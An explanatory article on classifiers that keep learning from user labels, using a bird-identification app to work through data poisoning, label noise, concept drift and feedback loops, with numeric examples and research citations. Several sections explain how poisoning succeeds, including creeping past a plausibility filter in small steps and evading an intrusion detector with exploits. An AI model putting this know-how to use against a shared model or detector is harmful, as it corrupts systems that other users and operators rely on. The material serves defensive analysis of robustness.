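# How users can change a classifier that keeps learning, and why its robustness is hard to guarantee

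## Classifiers that keep learning after release

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or assign a photograph to one of several thousand species. Most classifiers stop learning before they are released to the public. Others keep learning from their users' corrections, ratings and everyday behaviour, so users influence their later answers. Developers usually want this, because users collectively can recognise far more than the developers can. But people who are malicious, joking or sincerely wrong can also influence the classifier.

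A bird-identification app could keep learning from its users' answers. When a user photographs an animal, the app displays a name, the user confirms it or types a different one, and the app adjusts to fit the answer. Some users might photograph cats and answer "duck", either as a joke or because a young child is using the phone. If enough users do this, the app will start to show "duck" to other people who photograph cats. The number needed depends on how much each answer changes the app and how many other people answer "cat" in the meantime.

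### Labels, loss and the update rule

An example's label is the category that the learning program treats as correct, whether or not it is. If a user confirms "duck" under a picture of a cat, the picture's label is "duck".

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A small classifier may have a few dozen parameters, while an image network may have millions. The model uses the same parameters for every photograph, so adjusting them for one picture can change its answers for others.

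A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's answer fits the label. A common one, the logistic loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the label. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Training changes the parameters to make the loss smaller.

Online learning means updating a model from each new example or small batch as it arrives, while the model is in use. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, chose perhaps the most basic method of doing this, online gradient descent, which changes the parameters after each example by one rule:

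$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t)$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the examples. $\theta_t$ (theta) is the list of parameters when example $t$ arrives, $x_t$ is the input (the photograph, turned into numbers), $y_t$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little. Because of the minus sign, each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size $\eta$ (eta), often called the learning rate, sets how far one example moves the model.

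In the bird app, the model classifies a photograph using its current parameters $\theta_t$, the user supplies a label, and the program computes the gradient and updates the parameters. The next person to take a photograph, possibly on another continent, gets an answer from the updated parameters $\theta_{t+1}$.

The update rule treats $y_t$ as the correct label, but $y_t$ is whatever the user entered, regardless of which animal was in front of the camera. With the logistic loss, the gradient for a given input is larger when the model gave the label a lower probability. A good classifier that gives "cat" a high probability will therefore take a bigger step on a false "duck" than on another true "cat". Larger steps are sensible if surprising labels are informative, but they are a problem if users enter those labels as jokes.

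### Frozen, periodically retrained and online

A frozen model is one whose parameters do not change after release. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) describes this as the standard paradigm in machine learning, in which developers train the model, check it on data they held back, save it and stop modifying it. Most of the large AI models the public uses are also frozen. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) notes that a finished model does not typically keep learning as users give it information or tasks. A user may get a bizarre answer from a frozen classifier, but this does not change the classifier for the next user.

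Under periodic retraining, the operator replaces the model at intervals with a version that has learned from the data collected since the last one. iNaturalist, a platform where people post photographs of wild organisms and identify each other's finds, retrains its model on those photographs and identifications (iNaturalist, *What is computer vision*). It released a new model in July (iNaturalist, 2026), and its monthly bulletins list others in January, April and May. The May model added over 1,300 taxa (species or other groups).

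Users' corrections don't affect the classifier in use until the next release, so staff have time to check how they have changed the new version. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* describes staff charting the accuracy of each month's model to decide whether it is good enough to publish. This check is an update gate, a test that a new version must pass before it replaces the one in use.

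An online system keeps learning without a pause unless someone builds one in. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, studies such systems, in which a person teaches a machine to classify objects by demonstration and the machine learns from one data point at a time. The dissertation aims to keep performance acceptable during learning, because continuous updating exposes the system to unforeseen disruptions.

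The boundary between retraining and online learning is blurry. The suggestion model in the code editor Cursor is near that boundary. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to put a new version in front of users and collect the data for the next step. In practice, retraining and online learning differ in how long a correction waits before it takes effect and whether anyone can stop it during that time. A classifier retrained monthly, with no check before release, would make the same errors as an online learner, only later. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, groups retraining and online learning together because in both cases the system can change after deployment and its operators have to keep monitoring and re-testing it.

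Systems also differ in who shares the model. iNaturalist's website uses one shared model, so one person's identification can affect the suggestions another person gets. Sharing reduces each person's influence, because someone who labels cats as ducks for a joke is only one of many people labeling cats. But if a large enough group does the same, the suggestions change for everyone.

A personal model is a separate copy that learns from one user alone. Face ID, the face recognition in Apple's phones, is close to this. If the phone fails to recognise a face but the match was fairly close, and the user enters the passcode straight afterwards, Apple says the phone takes another capture and adds to its mathematical representation of the owner's face. The passcode labels the new capture as the owner's, so a brother who resembles the owner and knows the code could shift the stored face a little toward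 his own. Apple limits this shift by having the phone discard the new data after a finite number of unlocks, according to a passage from its 2017 paper quoted by the AI Incident Database.

Personal models mostly confine harm to the user who caused it, or at least to that user's device, but they are harder to test. The operator has as many models as users, and any of them may differ from the one it checked before release. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) raises this as a problem for certification, because two systems of the same type could come to behave differently after exposure to different environments. Even a shared model may exist in several versions at once. The live suggestions in iNaturalist's new phone app came from version 2.20 until July 2026, when the app moved to a slightly simplified form of the website's version 2.30.

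### What a user controls

A user can influence the model only through the input $x_t$ and the label $y_t$ in the update rule. How much control the user has over each depends on where the training signal comes from.

Explicit corrections give users the most control over what a classifier learns. Kiwibit, a maker of bird feeders with cameras, lets owners tap "Mark as misrecognized" and type in the species they think is correct, to help improve the model. A user who can choose both the picture and the name can label any animal as any species. Users cannot tell from the button alone whether their correction updates the model within a second or is stored for the next retraining.

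An operator can have someone other than the contributor label the training examples. Wang and colleagues call this a labeling oracle and analyse it as a defence against data poisoning, in which someone supplies training examples to make a model behave as they want and its operator does not. Their theorem covers a simple kind of classifier. If some honestly labelled examples, including arbitrarily small ones, push the parameters straight toward the attacker's target, the attacker can reach it quickly. If all the honestly labelled examples lie in a convex region that misses that direction, no number of them is enough. A prankster who could upload photographs but not label them would therefore have to find pictures that honest people call "duck" but that still shift what the model classifies as a duck toward cats, such as, perhaps, pictures of ducks on sofas. Whether such pictures exist depends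 on what ducks and their surroundings look like as much as on the algorithm.

Implicit signals are behaviour that the operator interprets as a verdict, such as clicking, accepting a suggestion or leaving an edit in place. *Adaptive Robust Learning using Latent Bernoulli Variables* (2023) mentions website clicks as a typical data stream for online learning. The user controls only the reaction, because the model has already chosen what to offer. If the bird app only lets people tap one of five suggested names, nobody can label a photo of a cat "duck" until "duck" is among the five. Implicit signals are plentiful but ambiguous. Someone might tap "duck" to confirm the name or to open the page about ducks, and the program records the same event for both.

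An operator can also use the model's own predictions as labels instead of asking users for a verdict. *Online semi-supervised perception* (2026) describes a face recogniser that learns this way in real time, without explicit feedback. As a safeguard, when a new image is too unlike those the program already holds, the program makes no prediction and leaves the image out of the update. Face ID does something similar after a successful match, when it may use the new capture for a limited number of further matches. Users of such a system control only which images arrive, how many and in what order. This gives them less power than a text box would, but there is also less to correct the system's mistakes. If the model mistakes a cat for a duck, the cat becomes another example of a duck before anyone has had the chance to object.

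These sources mix in practice. A user who doesn't know what the bird is may accept the name the model suggests, and the operator then receives the model's own guess recorded as a human identification. A contributor to the iNaturalist forum thread *Don't use computer vision* described a chain from misidentification to wrong automatic suggestion to further misidentification. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data it later learns from. The description is one user's diagnosis rather than a measurement, but such a loop can form without anyone acting maliciously.

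### Why operators accept the risk

A frozen model would prevent all of this, but it would become outdated as the right answers change. In late 2025, a revision of the Clements checklist, a standard list of the world's birds, split a species of small toucan, *Pteroglossus torquatus*, in two. Soon afterwards, a volunteer who checks toucan identifications noticed observers in Costa Rica and Panama choosing the newly separated species, *P. erythropygius*, far north of where it lives. A participant in the forum thread *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so* said the likely cause was that the training data predated the split, so the model could not tell the two species apart. Researchers call this concept drift, a change in the world that changes the right answer for a given input.

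The fix was to retrain the model on newer labels, but even a retrained model lagged behind the current ones. Another participant pointed to a new model built on data exported on November 16, 2025. If this was the model that iNaturalist announced on January 7, its data were seven weeks old at release. A delay like this gives operators a reason to update faster.

Labels also take a lot of work to produce. Birdbuddy, another maker of camera feeders, has its own team crop and sort the pictures and feeds at least 2,000 images per species into its network. That is feasible for the birds that regularly visit feeders. According to iNaturalist's *We're now modeling over 80,000 taxa! A conversation with Alex Shepard*, its model covered over 80,000 taxa by 2023. At Birdbuddy's rate, that would take at least 160 million labelled images. Expert volunteers cannot label everything either. Mongabay's *Smartphone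 app combines computer vision and crowdsourcing to explore Earth's biodiversity* (2017) reported that one birder had identified over 100,000 observations for other people, yet the community still took 18 days on average to name an observation.

Ordinary users supply pictures and names for free. On a given day, about 13,000 American birders send more than 20,000 checklists to eBird, a database of bird sightings, according to Knowing Machines' *Birds Through A Knowing Glass*. iNaturalist's training set grows by over a million photographs a month. An operator who stopped training the classifier on users' submissions would keep out the occasional cat labelled as a duck, but would also lose nearly all of the evidence about what the animals are.

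## How wrong corrections change a classifier, worked through in numbers

In a simple version of the bird app, we can count how many false "duck" corrections it takes before the app labels cats as ducks. Suppose the app reduces every photograph to a single number, its position on a line. Real ducks lie at 0 and cats lie at 8. For each label, the app stores one typical position, called a prototype, and it gives a new photograph the label of the nearest prototype. The "duck" prototype starts at 0. The "not a bird" prototype stays at 10 because it represents dogs, cars and garden chairs as well as cats.

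A cat at 8 is 2 away from "not a bird" and 8 away from "duck", so the app correctly labels it "not a bird" at first. The label changes to "duck" once the duck prototype passes 6, because the cat is then less than 2 away from that prototype.

### A constant step and a running mean

Let $m$ be the position of the duck prototype. When a user enters "duck" for a photograph at position $x$, the app moves the prototype part of the way towards it:

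$$m \leftarrow m + \eta\,(x - m)$$

This is online gradient descent again, with half the squared distance between photograph and prototype as the loss. Only the duck prototype moves. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, the first mislabelled cat moves it from 0 to 0.08 and the second moves it to about 0.16. Each cat closes 1% of the remaining gap, so after $k$ cats the prototype is at

$$m_k = 8\,(1 - 0.99^k)$$

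That is 3.2 after 50 cats and 5.1 after 100. The 138th cat takes it past 6, and from then on the app shows "duck" to anyone who photographs a cat. With a step size of 0.1 this would take only 14 cats, and with 0.001 it would take 1,386.

The operator could instead set the prototype to the running mean of every photograph that users have called a duck. The update rule is the same, except that the step size is one divided by the number of photographs so far, so it keeps shrinking. If the app has already averaged 10,000 real ducks, the first cat moves the prototype by only 0.0008. After $k$ cats the prototype is at $8k/(10{,}000 + k)$, which passes 6 when $k$ passes 30,000, so the prank now takes just over 30,000 photographs instead of 138.

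The running mean also adapts to real changes as slowly as it does to wrong corrections. Suppose a new phone camera makes real ducks appear at 2 instead of 0. With a constant step of 0.01, the prototype covers half that distance after 69 new photographs, compared with 10,000 for the running mean.

The running mean is also slow to repair. After 40,000 cats, it takes 3,334 real ducks to bring the prototype back below 6, and after 60,000 it takes more than 10,000. With the constant step, 29 real ducks in a row are enough however long the prank went on, because the prototype can never get beyond 8.

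A shrinking step protects the app only if the early photographs were correctly labelled. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, attacked simple two-class classifiers with three kinds of step: a constant step, a step divided by the square root of the number of examples so far, and a step divided by that number itself, as in a running mean. The attacks worked best against the classifiers whose step shrank fastest. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that these classifiers depended too heavily on a few early examples, and the attacks did concentrate on the start of the stream.

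This seems to contradict the bird example, but the sizes of the steps probably account for the difference. On handwritten digits, the constant step was 0.005. The fast-shrinking step began at about 0.25 and took 50 of the stream's 400 examples to fall to 0.005. The classifier had started from clean data, but steps that large could soon override what it had learned from that data. The bird app's running mean starts with a step of about 0.0001 because 10,000 real ducks already count towards it. Without them, the first photograph would set the prototype. A running mean would therefore help pranksters who were the first to find a newly added species.

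### When honest users keep answering

The figure of 138 assumes that nobody photographs a duck during the prank. Suppose instead that a share $p$ of the photographs that users call ducks show cats, and the rest show real ducks. The ducks pull the prototype back as the cats pull it up, so the average movement per photograph is $\eta(8p - m)$. This is zero when $m = 8p$, so the prototype settles near $8p$. It stays beyond 6 in the long run only if $p$ is more than 0.75.

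Reaching three false labels for every true one can take only a few reports, because $p$ is a share of the "duck" labels alone, and the app's million sparrows don't count towards it. If honest users report some rare duck twice a week, seven false reports a week are enough to change the classifier's answer eventually.

With a constant step, timing matters as well as the share. Suppose the app receives 10,000 photographs of real ducks a month. The 138 cats are then about 1.4% of the month's "duck" labels, far below 75%, but if they all arrive in one quiet hour, the app labels the next cat a duck. A single real duck then brings the prototype back to 5.94, so the pranksters have to keep sending cats to make the error last. Sending them in a burst doesn't help against a running mean, which gives the same result whatever order the photographs arrive in.

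The threshold of 0.75 is also not perfectly sharp. At $p = 0.7$ the prototype averages 5.6, but each photograph moves it, and with a step of 0.01 its position has a standard deviation of about 0.26. It is therefore beyond 6 roughly 6% of the time, so some users who photograph cats will see "duck".

So far the example has left out users who photograph cats and label them honestly. If the app let the "not a bird" prototype learn too, their answers would pull it from 10 towards 8. With that prototype at 9, the duck prototype would have to pass 7 before cats changed label, which would take 207 false labels instead of 138. With it at exactly 8, no number of false labels would be enough. Honest answers about cats would therefore protect cats from being mislabelled better than honest answers about ducks, which only slow the duck prototype down.

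### What a test on ducks misses

When the duck prototype has reached 6, a real duck at 0 is 6 away from it and 10 away from "not a bird", so the app still calls it a duck. It would do so even with the prototype at 8. An operator who tests the app on a thousand photographs of ducks gets a perfect score both before and after the prank.

Meanwhile, the app may have started to get other animals wrong. The dividing line between the two labels is halfway between the prototypes, so it moves from 5 to 8 as the duck prototype moves from 0 to 6. If squirrels lie at 6, the app labels them ducks after only 29 mislabelled cats, although nobody has mislabelled a squirrel. An operator who suspected a cat prank and tested the app on cats at that point would find nothing wrong.

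### The share near the input

The prototype learner represents all ducks with one number, so it can only start labeling cats as ducks if the whole duck category moves, and every real duck reduces that movement. More flexible classifiers can change their answer for cats without changing their answer for ducks.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is the clearest case. It stores its training examples and gives a new photograph the majority label among, say, the five most similar ones. Suppose the bird app works this way and holds a million honestly labelled birds. Hardly anyone uploads a cat to a bird app except as a joke, so the only cats it holds are 50 that pranksters have labelled as ducks. They make up 0.005% of the examples and would move the duck prototype by 0.0004 in a running mean over a million photographs. But when someone photographs a cat, the five most similar examples are all prank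 cats, so the app labels it a duck. It would do the same if pranksters had uploaded only three cats, since three of the five is a majority.

The effect of wrong corrections therefore depends on their share of the examples near the input being classified. The pranksters supplied all of the app's cat examples, though only a tiny share of its examples overall. Adding another million correctly labeled birds would not reduce the pranksters' share near a cat, because none of those birds is close to one.

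The operator could change this by adding a modest number of correctly labeled cats. With 1,000 of them, the prank cats fall to just under 5% of the examples in that region. If the prank cats are scattered evenly among the others, the chance that at least three of a new picture's five nearest examples are prank cats is about one in a thousand. But if the prank cats are all pictures of the same tabby, new pictures of that tabby will still get the wrong label.

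A large neural network falls somewhere between these two learners. It uses the same parameters for every photograph, so a false label can still affect its answers about other animals, as it did with the squirrels. But with millions of parameters, it can also fit a small group of odd labels without changing its other answers much. Experiments on language models suggest something similar.

This makes it hard to reassure anyone with an overall error rate. A rate of one false label in 10,000 is good news if the false labels are spread thinly over everything users photograph, but it is little reassurance if they are all about cats.

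### Getting past a filter in small steps

An operator could try to block the mislabelled cats by rejecting implausible labels. Suppose the original app, with its prototypes, learns from a "duck" label only if the photograph lies within a distance $r$ of the duck prototype, and $r$ is 2. Cats at 8 are too far away, so the app ignores them, no matter how many it receives.

A patient prankster can start with a photograph closer to the prototype. The app will accept one at 2, perhaps of a duck on a sofa, and the prototype will move slightly towards it. The limit of what the app accepts moves by the same amount, so the next photograph can be slightly further out. Repeating this moves the prototype towards the cats, and the filter accepts every photograph along the way.

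The fastest way to do it is to place each photograph exactly $r$ ahead of the prototype. With a constant step, each one moves the prototype by $\eta r$, so $i$ of them move it by $\eta r i$. With a running mean over $n$ earlier photographs, the first moves it by $r/(n+1)$, the second by $r/(n+2)$, and so on. The sum of these shrinking moves is close to the area under the curve $r/x$ between $n$ and $n+i$, which is

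$$r \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

A displacement of $D$ times $r$ therefore takes about $n(e^D - 1)$ photographs. The table compares a running mean over 1,000 earlier photographs with a constant step of 0.001, which equals the running mean's initial step.

| Displacement | Running mean, $n = 1{,}000$ | Constant step, $\eta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1r$ | 105 | 100 |
| $r$ | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
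| $3r$ | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| $5r$ | about 147,000 | 5,000 |
| $10r$ | about 22 million | 10,000 |

In the bird app, the prototype has to move a distance of 6, which is $3r$. With the original step of 0.01, the prankster needs just over 300 photographs, a little more than double the 138 needed without the filter. With the running mean over 10,000 ducks, the filter raises the number from 30,000 to about 191,000.

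These formulas come from research on intrusion detection, where a program watches the traffic to a computer and flags anything unusual. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies a detector that averages the normal traffic it has seen and raises an alarm when a new item lies further than $r$ from that average, or centroid. The detector learns only from items it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular harmful item, so they send harmless-looking items to move the average towards it.

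Kloft and Laskov's Theorem 3 shows that if the detector averages everything it has ever accepted, the displacement is at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$, in units of $r$. They credit Nelson and Joseph with showing in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially in this case. Theorem 4 shows that the displacement is exactly $i/n$ if the average always has the weight of $n$ items, which amounts to a constant step of $1/n$. Kloft and Laskov call the logarithmic result optimistic but not very useful, since a detector that never discards anything can't adjust when normal traffic changes.

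They also compared rules for choosing which old item to drop when a new one comes in. Dropping the oldest item, or a random one, gives essentially the same straight-line growth. Dropping the item most similar to the new one keeps the stored examples varied, but in simulations with 100 stored points the displacement still grew in a straight line, and faster the more dimensions the data had. This rule did about as well as keeping everything when the data had two dimensions, but worse than the plain constant step when it had 100 dimensions. Photographs have a great many dimensions, so this result is not encouraging for the bird app.

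### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

So far the attacker has had the detector to itself. Kloft and Laskov's Theorem 8 lets a share $\nu$ (nu) of the items come from the attacker and the rest from honest traffic centred on the starting point. An attack item moves the average forward by $1/n$, in units of $r$. An honest item moves it back, on average, by $1/n$ of the distance $D$ it has already travelled. Weighting the two by their shares gives the average movement per item:

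$$\frac{\nu - (1-\nu)\,D}{n}$$

The further the average has moved, the harder the honest items pull it back, until their pull balances the attacker's push at a displacement of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii. The expected displacement never exceeds this (Corollary 9), and when $n$ is large the actual displacement stays close to the expected one. An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can therefore move the average by at most about 0.053 radii, even with unlimited time. For some purposes this is a better guarantee than that of the running mean, which only slows the attack.

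For the bird app, a displacement of $3r$ requires $\nu/(1-\nu)$ to exceed 3, so $\nu$ has to exceed 0.75. This is the same threshold as without the filter, because by the time the prototype reaches 6, the prankster's photographs lie at 8, where the cats are.

Unfortunately, the theorem assumes that the detector goes on accepting honest items throughout. In the bird app it wouldn't. Once the duck prototype passes 2, real ducks at 0 are more than $r$ away, and the filter throws them out. From then on only the prankster's photographs count. To get that far, the prankster needs $\nu/(1-\nu)$ to exceed 1, which takes just over half of the "duck" labels instead of three quarters. The filter has turned against the people it was meant to protect. (Real ducks vary, of course, so some would start to fail the filter earlier than this and others later.)

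Kloft and Laskov deal with this by watching how many honest items the detector rejects. If that rate goes above a limit $\alpha$, the operator treats it as a sign of attack and goes back to a safe earlier version. Their Theorem 12 then caps the expected displacement at

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 5% attack traffic and a 0.5% limit on false alarms, the cap is 0.058 radii, slightly above the simpler theorem's 0.053. The proof assumes that honest traffic is symmetrical along the direction of the attack, so that going back to the safe version doesn't help the attacker.

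Once the bird app's prototype moves past 2, the app still labels every real duck correctly, but its filter rejects them all, so the app no longer learns from them. The earlier test on ducks misses this change, but this alarm would catch it. An operator who kept some photographs of known ducks and checked whether they still passed the filter would notice the attack a third of the way along, long before any cat changed label.

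### The bounds on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on requests to a web server, which they recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They drew 2,950 requests at random from 145,069 to represent normal traffic. They used 20 exploits, inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code, as the harmful items. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

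In one experiment, the attacker controlled all the incoming data. The detector held 250 requests, and each new request replaced the one most similar to it. To get an exploit accepted, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the original requests, which is fewer than 90 in every case. The displacement grew linearly, at about half the rate that theory gives for a constant step. Kloft and Laskov attribute the shortfall to the approximations they needed to turn ideal attack points into real requests.

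They then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need for each exploit, which ranged from 5.5% for the exploit closest to normal traffic to 15.2% for the furthest. In simulations, the attack with the furthest exploit failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, while the attack with the closest failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) had earlier reported the same shares and noted that they could be a major limitation for attackers on sites with high traffic. On a site with little traffic, however, 5% may be only a handful of requests.

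To set the alarm, they measured how often the detector rejected honest requests during attacks of various strengths, and chose 0.5% as a workable limit. A lower limit would have switched off learning almost permanently. They suggest holding new data back from the detector, for example for 24 hours, until the operator can estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence. A 24-hour delay in effect turns an online learner into one that retrains daily behind an update gate.

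All 20 exploits lay close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the detector's boundary. At such distances it makes little difference whether the detector keeps every past item in its average. Moving the average by 0.179 radii takes 179 attack items with a constant step of 0.001 and about 196 with a running mean that already covers 1,000 items, because the running mean's shift grows logarithmically, which is almost linear at first. The very large numbers lower in the table apply only to targets several radii away. A running mean may therefore protect well against an attack that gets cats labelled as ducks, but hardly at all against one that gets one kind of gull labelled as another that looks much like it.

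### What the attacker has to know and make

Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who knows the algorithm and the exact state of the detector at every moment. They justify this by arguing that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, and that an attacker who can watch the same traffic can rebuild the detector fairly well anyway.

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker who knows somewhat less. This attacker sees the current model and the data so far, but not what will arrive next, and replans after seeing the effect of each move. An attacker who doesn't know the distribution of the data may do worse than one who does, and the paper proves that the gap is at most proportional to the error in the attacker's estimate of that distribution. When the data come from a fixed, finite set, the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number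 of examples the attacker has seen. Unlike any user of the bird app, this attacker can also alter other people's examples before they reach the learner.

The prankster also has to find or make a picture that the classifier places at 2.02, which is harder than choosing that point on a line. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, count this as a serious weakness of earlier attacks. For nonlinear classifiers, those attacks specified points only in the feature space, the internal representation that the classifier computes from an input, and an attacker has no practical way to place data there directly. Their own method works on the inputs themselves. Kloft and Laskov accept that their analysis overestimates the attacker in such cases, but consider that safer than underestimating the attacker.

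They got around the problem for web requests by joining pieces of normal requests and hiding the result in a part of the message that the server ignores. A prankster with a phone can do something cruder, such as photographing ducks on sofas, then toy ducks beside a cat, then the cat. After each upload, the prankster can point the phone at the cat to check whether the answer has changed.

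## How drift, honest disagreement and poisoning differ

The same 138 photographs of cats could come from a prankster, a nursery class sharing a tablet, or a fault in the app that attaches answers to the wrong pictures. The duck prototype would end up in the same place each time, but the operator would want to respond differently, by blocking the prankster, making the screen clearer for the children, or repairing the fault. Researchers have several names for the ways a classifier and its labels can change. The names overlap because some describe the world, some describe the data or the model, and "poisoning" also describes a motive.

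### Changes in the world, the photographs and the model

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that $y$ is the right label for input $x$, and $P(x)$ the probability that input $x$ arrives. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. For example, when the Clements checklist split a toucan species in two, the right label for some old photographs changed. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls a change in $P(y \mid x)$ real concept drift and a change in $P(x)$ alone virtual drift.

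Other papers define drift differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift as a change in $P(x \mid y)$, or what inputs with a given label look like. The narrower definition suits a bird app best because it covers only the changes that make an old answer wrong.

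When users start sending different inputs, the old answers stay right, but the change can still cause errors. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In zoom-in drift, most inputs come from a small part of the range the app already covered, which could happen if it becomes popular with owners of bird feeders. Expansionary drift brings inputs unlike any the app has learned from, such as photographs of Australian birds after it launches there. The mix of species can also change while each species looks the same, as in a winter when unusually many waxwings reach Britain. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls this prior probability shift.

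*Learning from Data Streams* doesn't count foreseeable changes, such as hotter summers, as drift. Male ducks of many species lose their bright plumage every summer, so a model that has learned from a full year of ducks has nothing new to learn from the change. An online learner with a large constant step size may still adjust to the summer plumage, and then do worse on bright males when they reappear in autumn.

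Label noise means wrong labels that have no pattern, such as when people tap the name next to the one they wanted. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, attribute it to random or human error without malicious intent. A classifier can tolerate a lot of noise if the errors are spread over many wrong labels. Suppose 60% of users misname some species, but their answers are split evenly among ten wrong names. Each wrong name gets 6% of the labels, so the right name is still the most common, with 40%. If those users all chose the same wrong name, it would get 60% of the labels and outnumber the right one.

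Forgetting is a change in the model alone. Since a neural network's classes share parameters, training it on new classes can make it much worse at old ones. An online bird app that receives no swallows all winter may be worse at recognizing them by spring, even though every label it received was correct. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), 40 students taught a robot five new household objects in each of five sessions and then asked it to find objects on a table. Half the students had a robot whose network trained only on the current session's objects. It found 52% of the requested objects in the first session and 26% in the fifth. The other half had a robot that stored a few typical points for each object, much as the bird app stores prototypes, and its accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%.

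User-induced drift is any change that users' input causes in the model's behaviour, whether or not the right answers have changed. It can therefore coincide with concept drift. When users adopt the new toucan name and the model learns it from them, both kinds of drift occur, and the change to the model is desirable.

### When the app's answers become its labels

A feedback loop can preserve a wrong answer even if most people who decide for themselves get it right. Suppose 60% of the people who photograph a coot, a black waterbird that is not a duck, accept whatever name the app suggests. The other 40% decide for themselves, and 80% of them answer "coot" while the rest answer "duck".

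If the app suggests "coot", 92% of the labels will be "coot", and if it suggests "duck", 68% will be "duck". An operator who retrains the app on the majority label will therefore preserve whichever answer it started with. Among these users, a wrong suggestion can persist if more than 37.5% accept suggestions without checking.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this kind of cycle "performative prediction", a term from a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt. A performative prediction influences the outcome it predicts. This changes the environment, which produces new data, and the operator retrains the model on that data.

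*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) models the outcome as a function of the input and, in part, of the prediction itself. One of its examples is the property company Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. By contrast, the bird app's predictions can change how a coot is recorded but not what species it is, so anyone who goes back to the photograph can still find the mistake.

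The operator won't find it by checking the app against its users' labels, though. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however strongly the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Similarly, with the coots, most of the labels the app receives match its suggestion whether it suggests "coot" or "duck", so the operator can't conclude from a majority match that the suggestion is right.

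### Whether poisoning requires intent

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines poisoning attacks as those in which "an adversary interferes with a model during its training stage". In data poisoning, the adversary "controls part of the training data" by inserting or modifying examples.

Neither definition explicitly requires intent for poisoning, and the glossary has no entry for "adversary". But the first gives inserting "malicious training data" as an example. NIST also says that attacks like these can damage a classifier by disrupting its service or by making its predictions wrong, and it calls both "deliberate interference". In the second case, it adds that the predictions match the adversary's objective. Intent therefore seems to be part of what NIST means by an adversary. A thousand people who mistake coots for ducks change the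 model by supplying part of its training data, but they have no objective for the model.

NIST separates attacks at the "training stage" from attacks on a model in use, but an online learner is in both stages at once. NIST allows for this overlap, since it counts what users did to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from them after its release, as poisoning.

The update rule produces the same model whatever the users' motives, so an operator can ignore intent when checking only whether the app works. Intent matters when the operator tries to fix the problem. If the app displays a note saying that coots have white bills, honest users will make fewer mistakes. A prankster will ignore the note, and will respond to a filter by sending pictures that get past it. The law may also treat honest mistakes and deliberate ones differently. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity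 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read that act as covering unintentional causes under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity.

### Jokers, coots and robins

Suppose a man labels a photograph of his own cat "duck". If he only wants to make a friend laugh and doesn't know that the app learns, the wrong label is label noise, because he isn't trying to change the model. If he wants the app to classify strangers' cats as ducks, the same photograph and label are an attempt at data poisoning, even though one photograph moves the prototype by only 0.08 and nobody will notice.

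The thousand people who mistake coots for ducks are harder to classify. They aren't poisoning the app, because they are trying to help it. There is no concept drift, because neither coots nor their name has changed. Their errors all point the same way, so unlike random noise, they don't cancel out as the app collects more of them. The term "user-induced drift" fits, and if the app starts to suggest "duck" for coots, a feedback loop will probably follow. A filter that rejects unusual labels would make matters worse, because it would reject the correct labels from the few birders who answer "coot".

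British and American users mean different birds by "robin", and both are right. In Britain, a robin is a small bird with an orange face and breast (*Erithacus rubecula*). In the United States, it is a much larger thrush (*Turdus migratorius*). If people label only their local birds, no photograph gets contradictory labels, and a flexible classifier can learn that both birds are "robin". The prototype app would struggle because it stores only one position per label. If European robins lie at 2 and American ones at 6, and equal numbers of each arrive, the prototype will settle around 4, where a different bird may lie.

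The labels start to conflict once people name each other's photographs. Suppose British users label the American bird "thrush" while Americans label it "robin". If the British share of answers falls from 80% to 30% as the app spreads, the majority label for the same photograph changes from "thrush" to "robin". In the training data this looks like concept drift, although neither the bird nor the name each group uses for it has changed. The operator can avoid the problem by storing scientific names and showing each user the common name used in their country.

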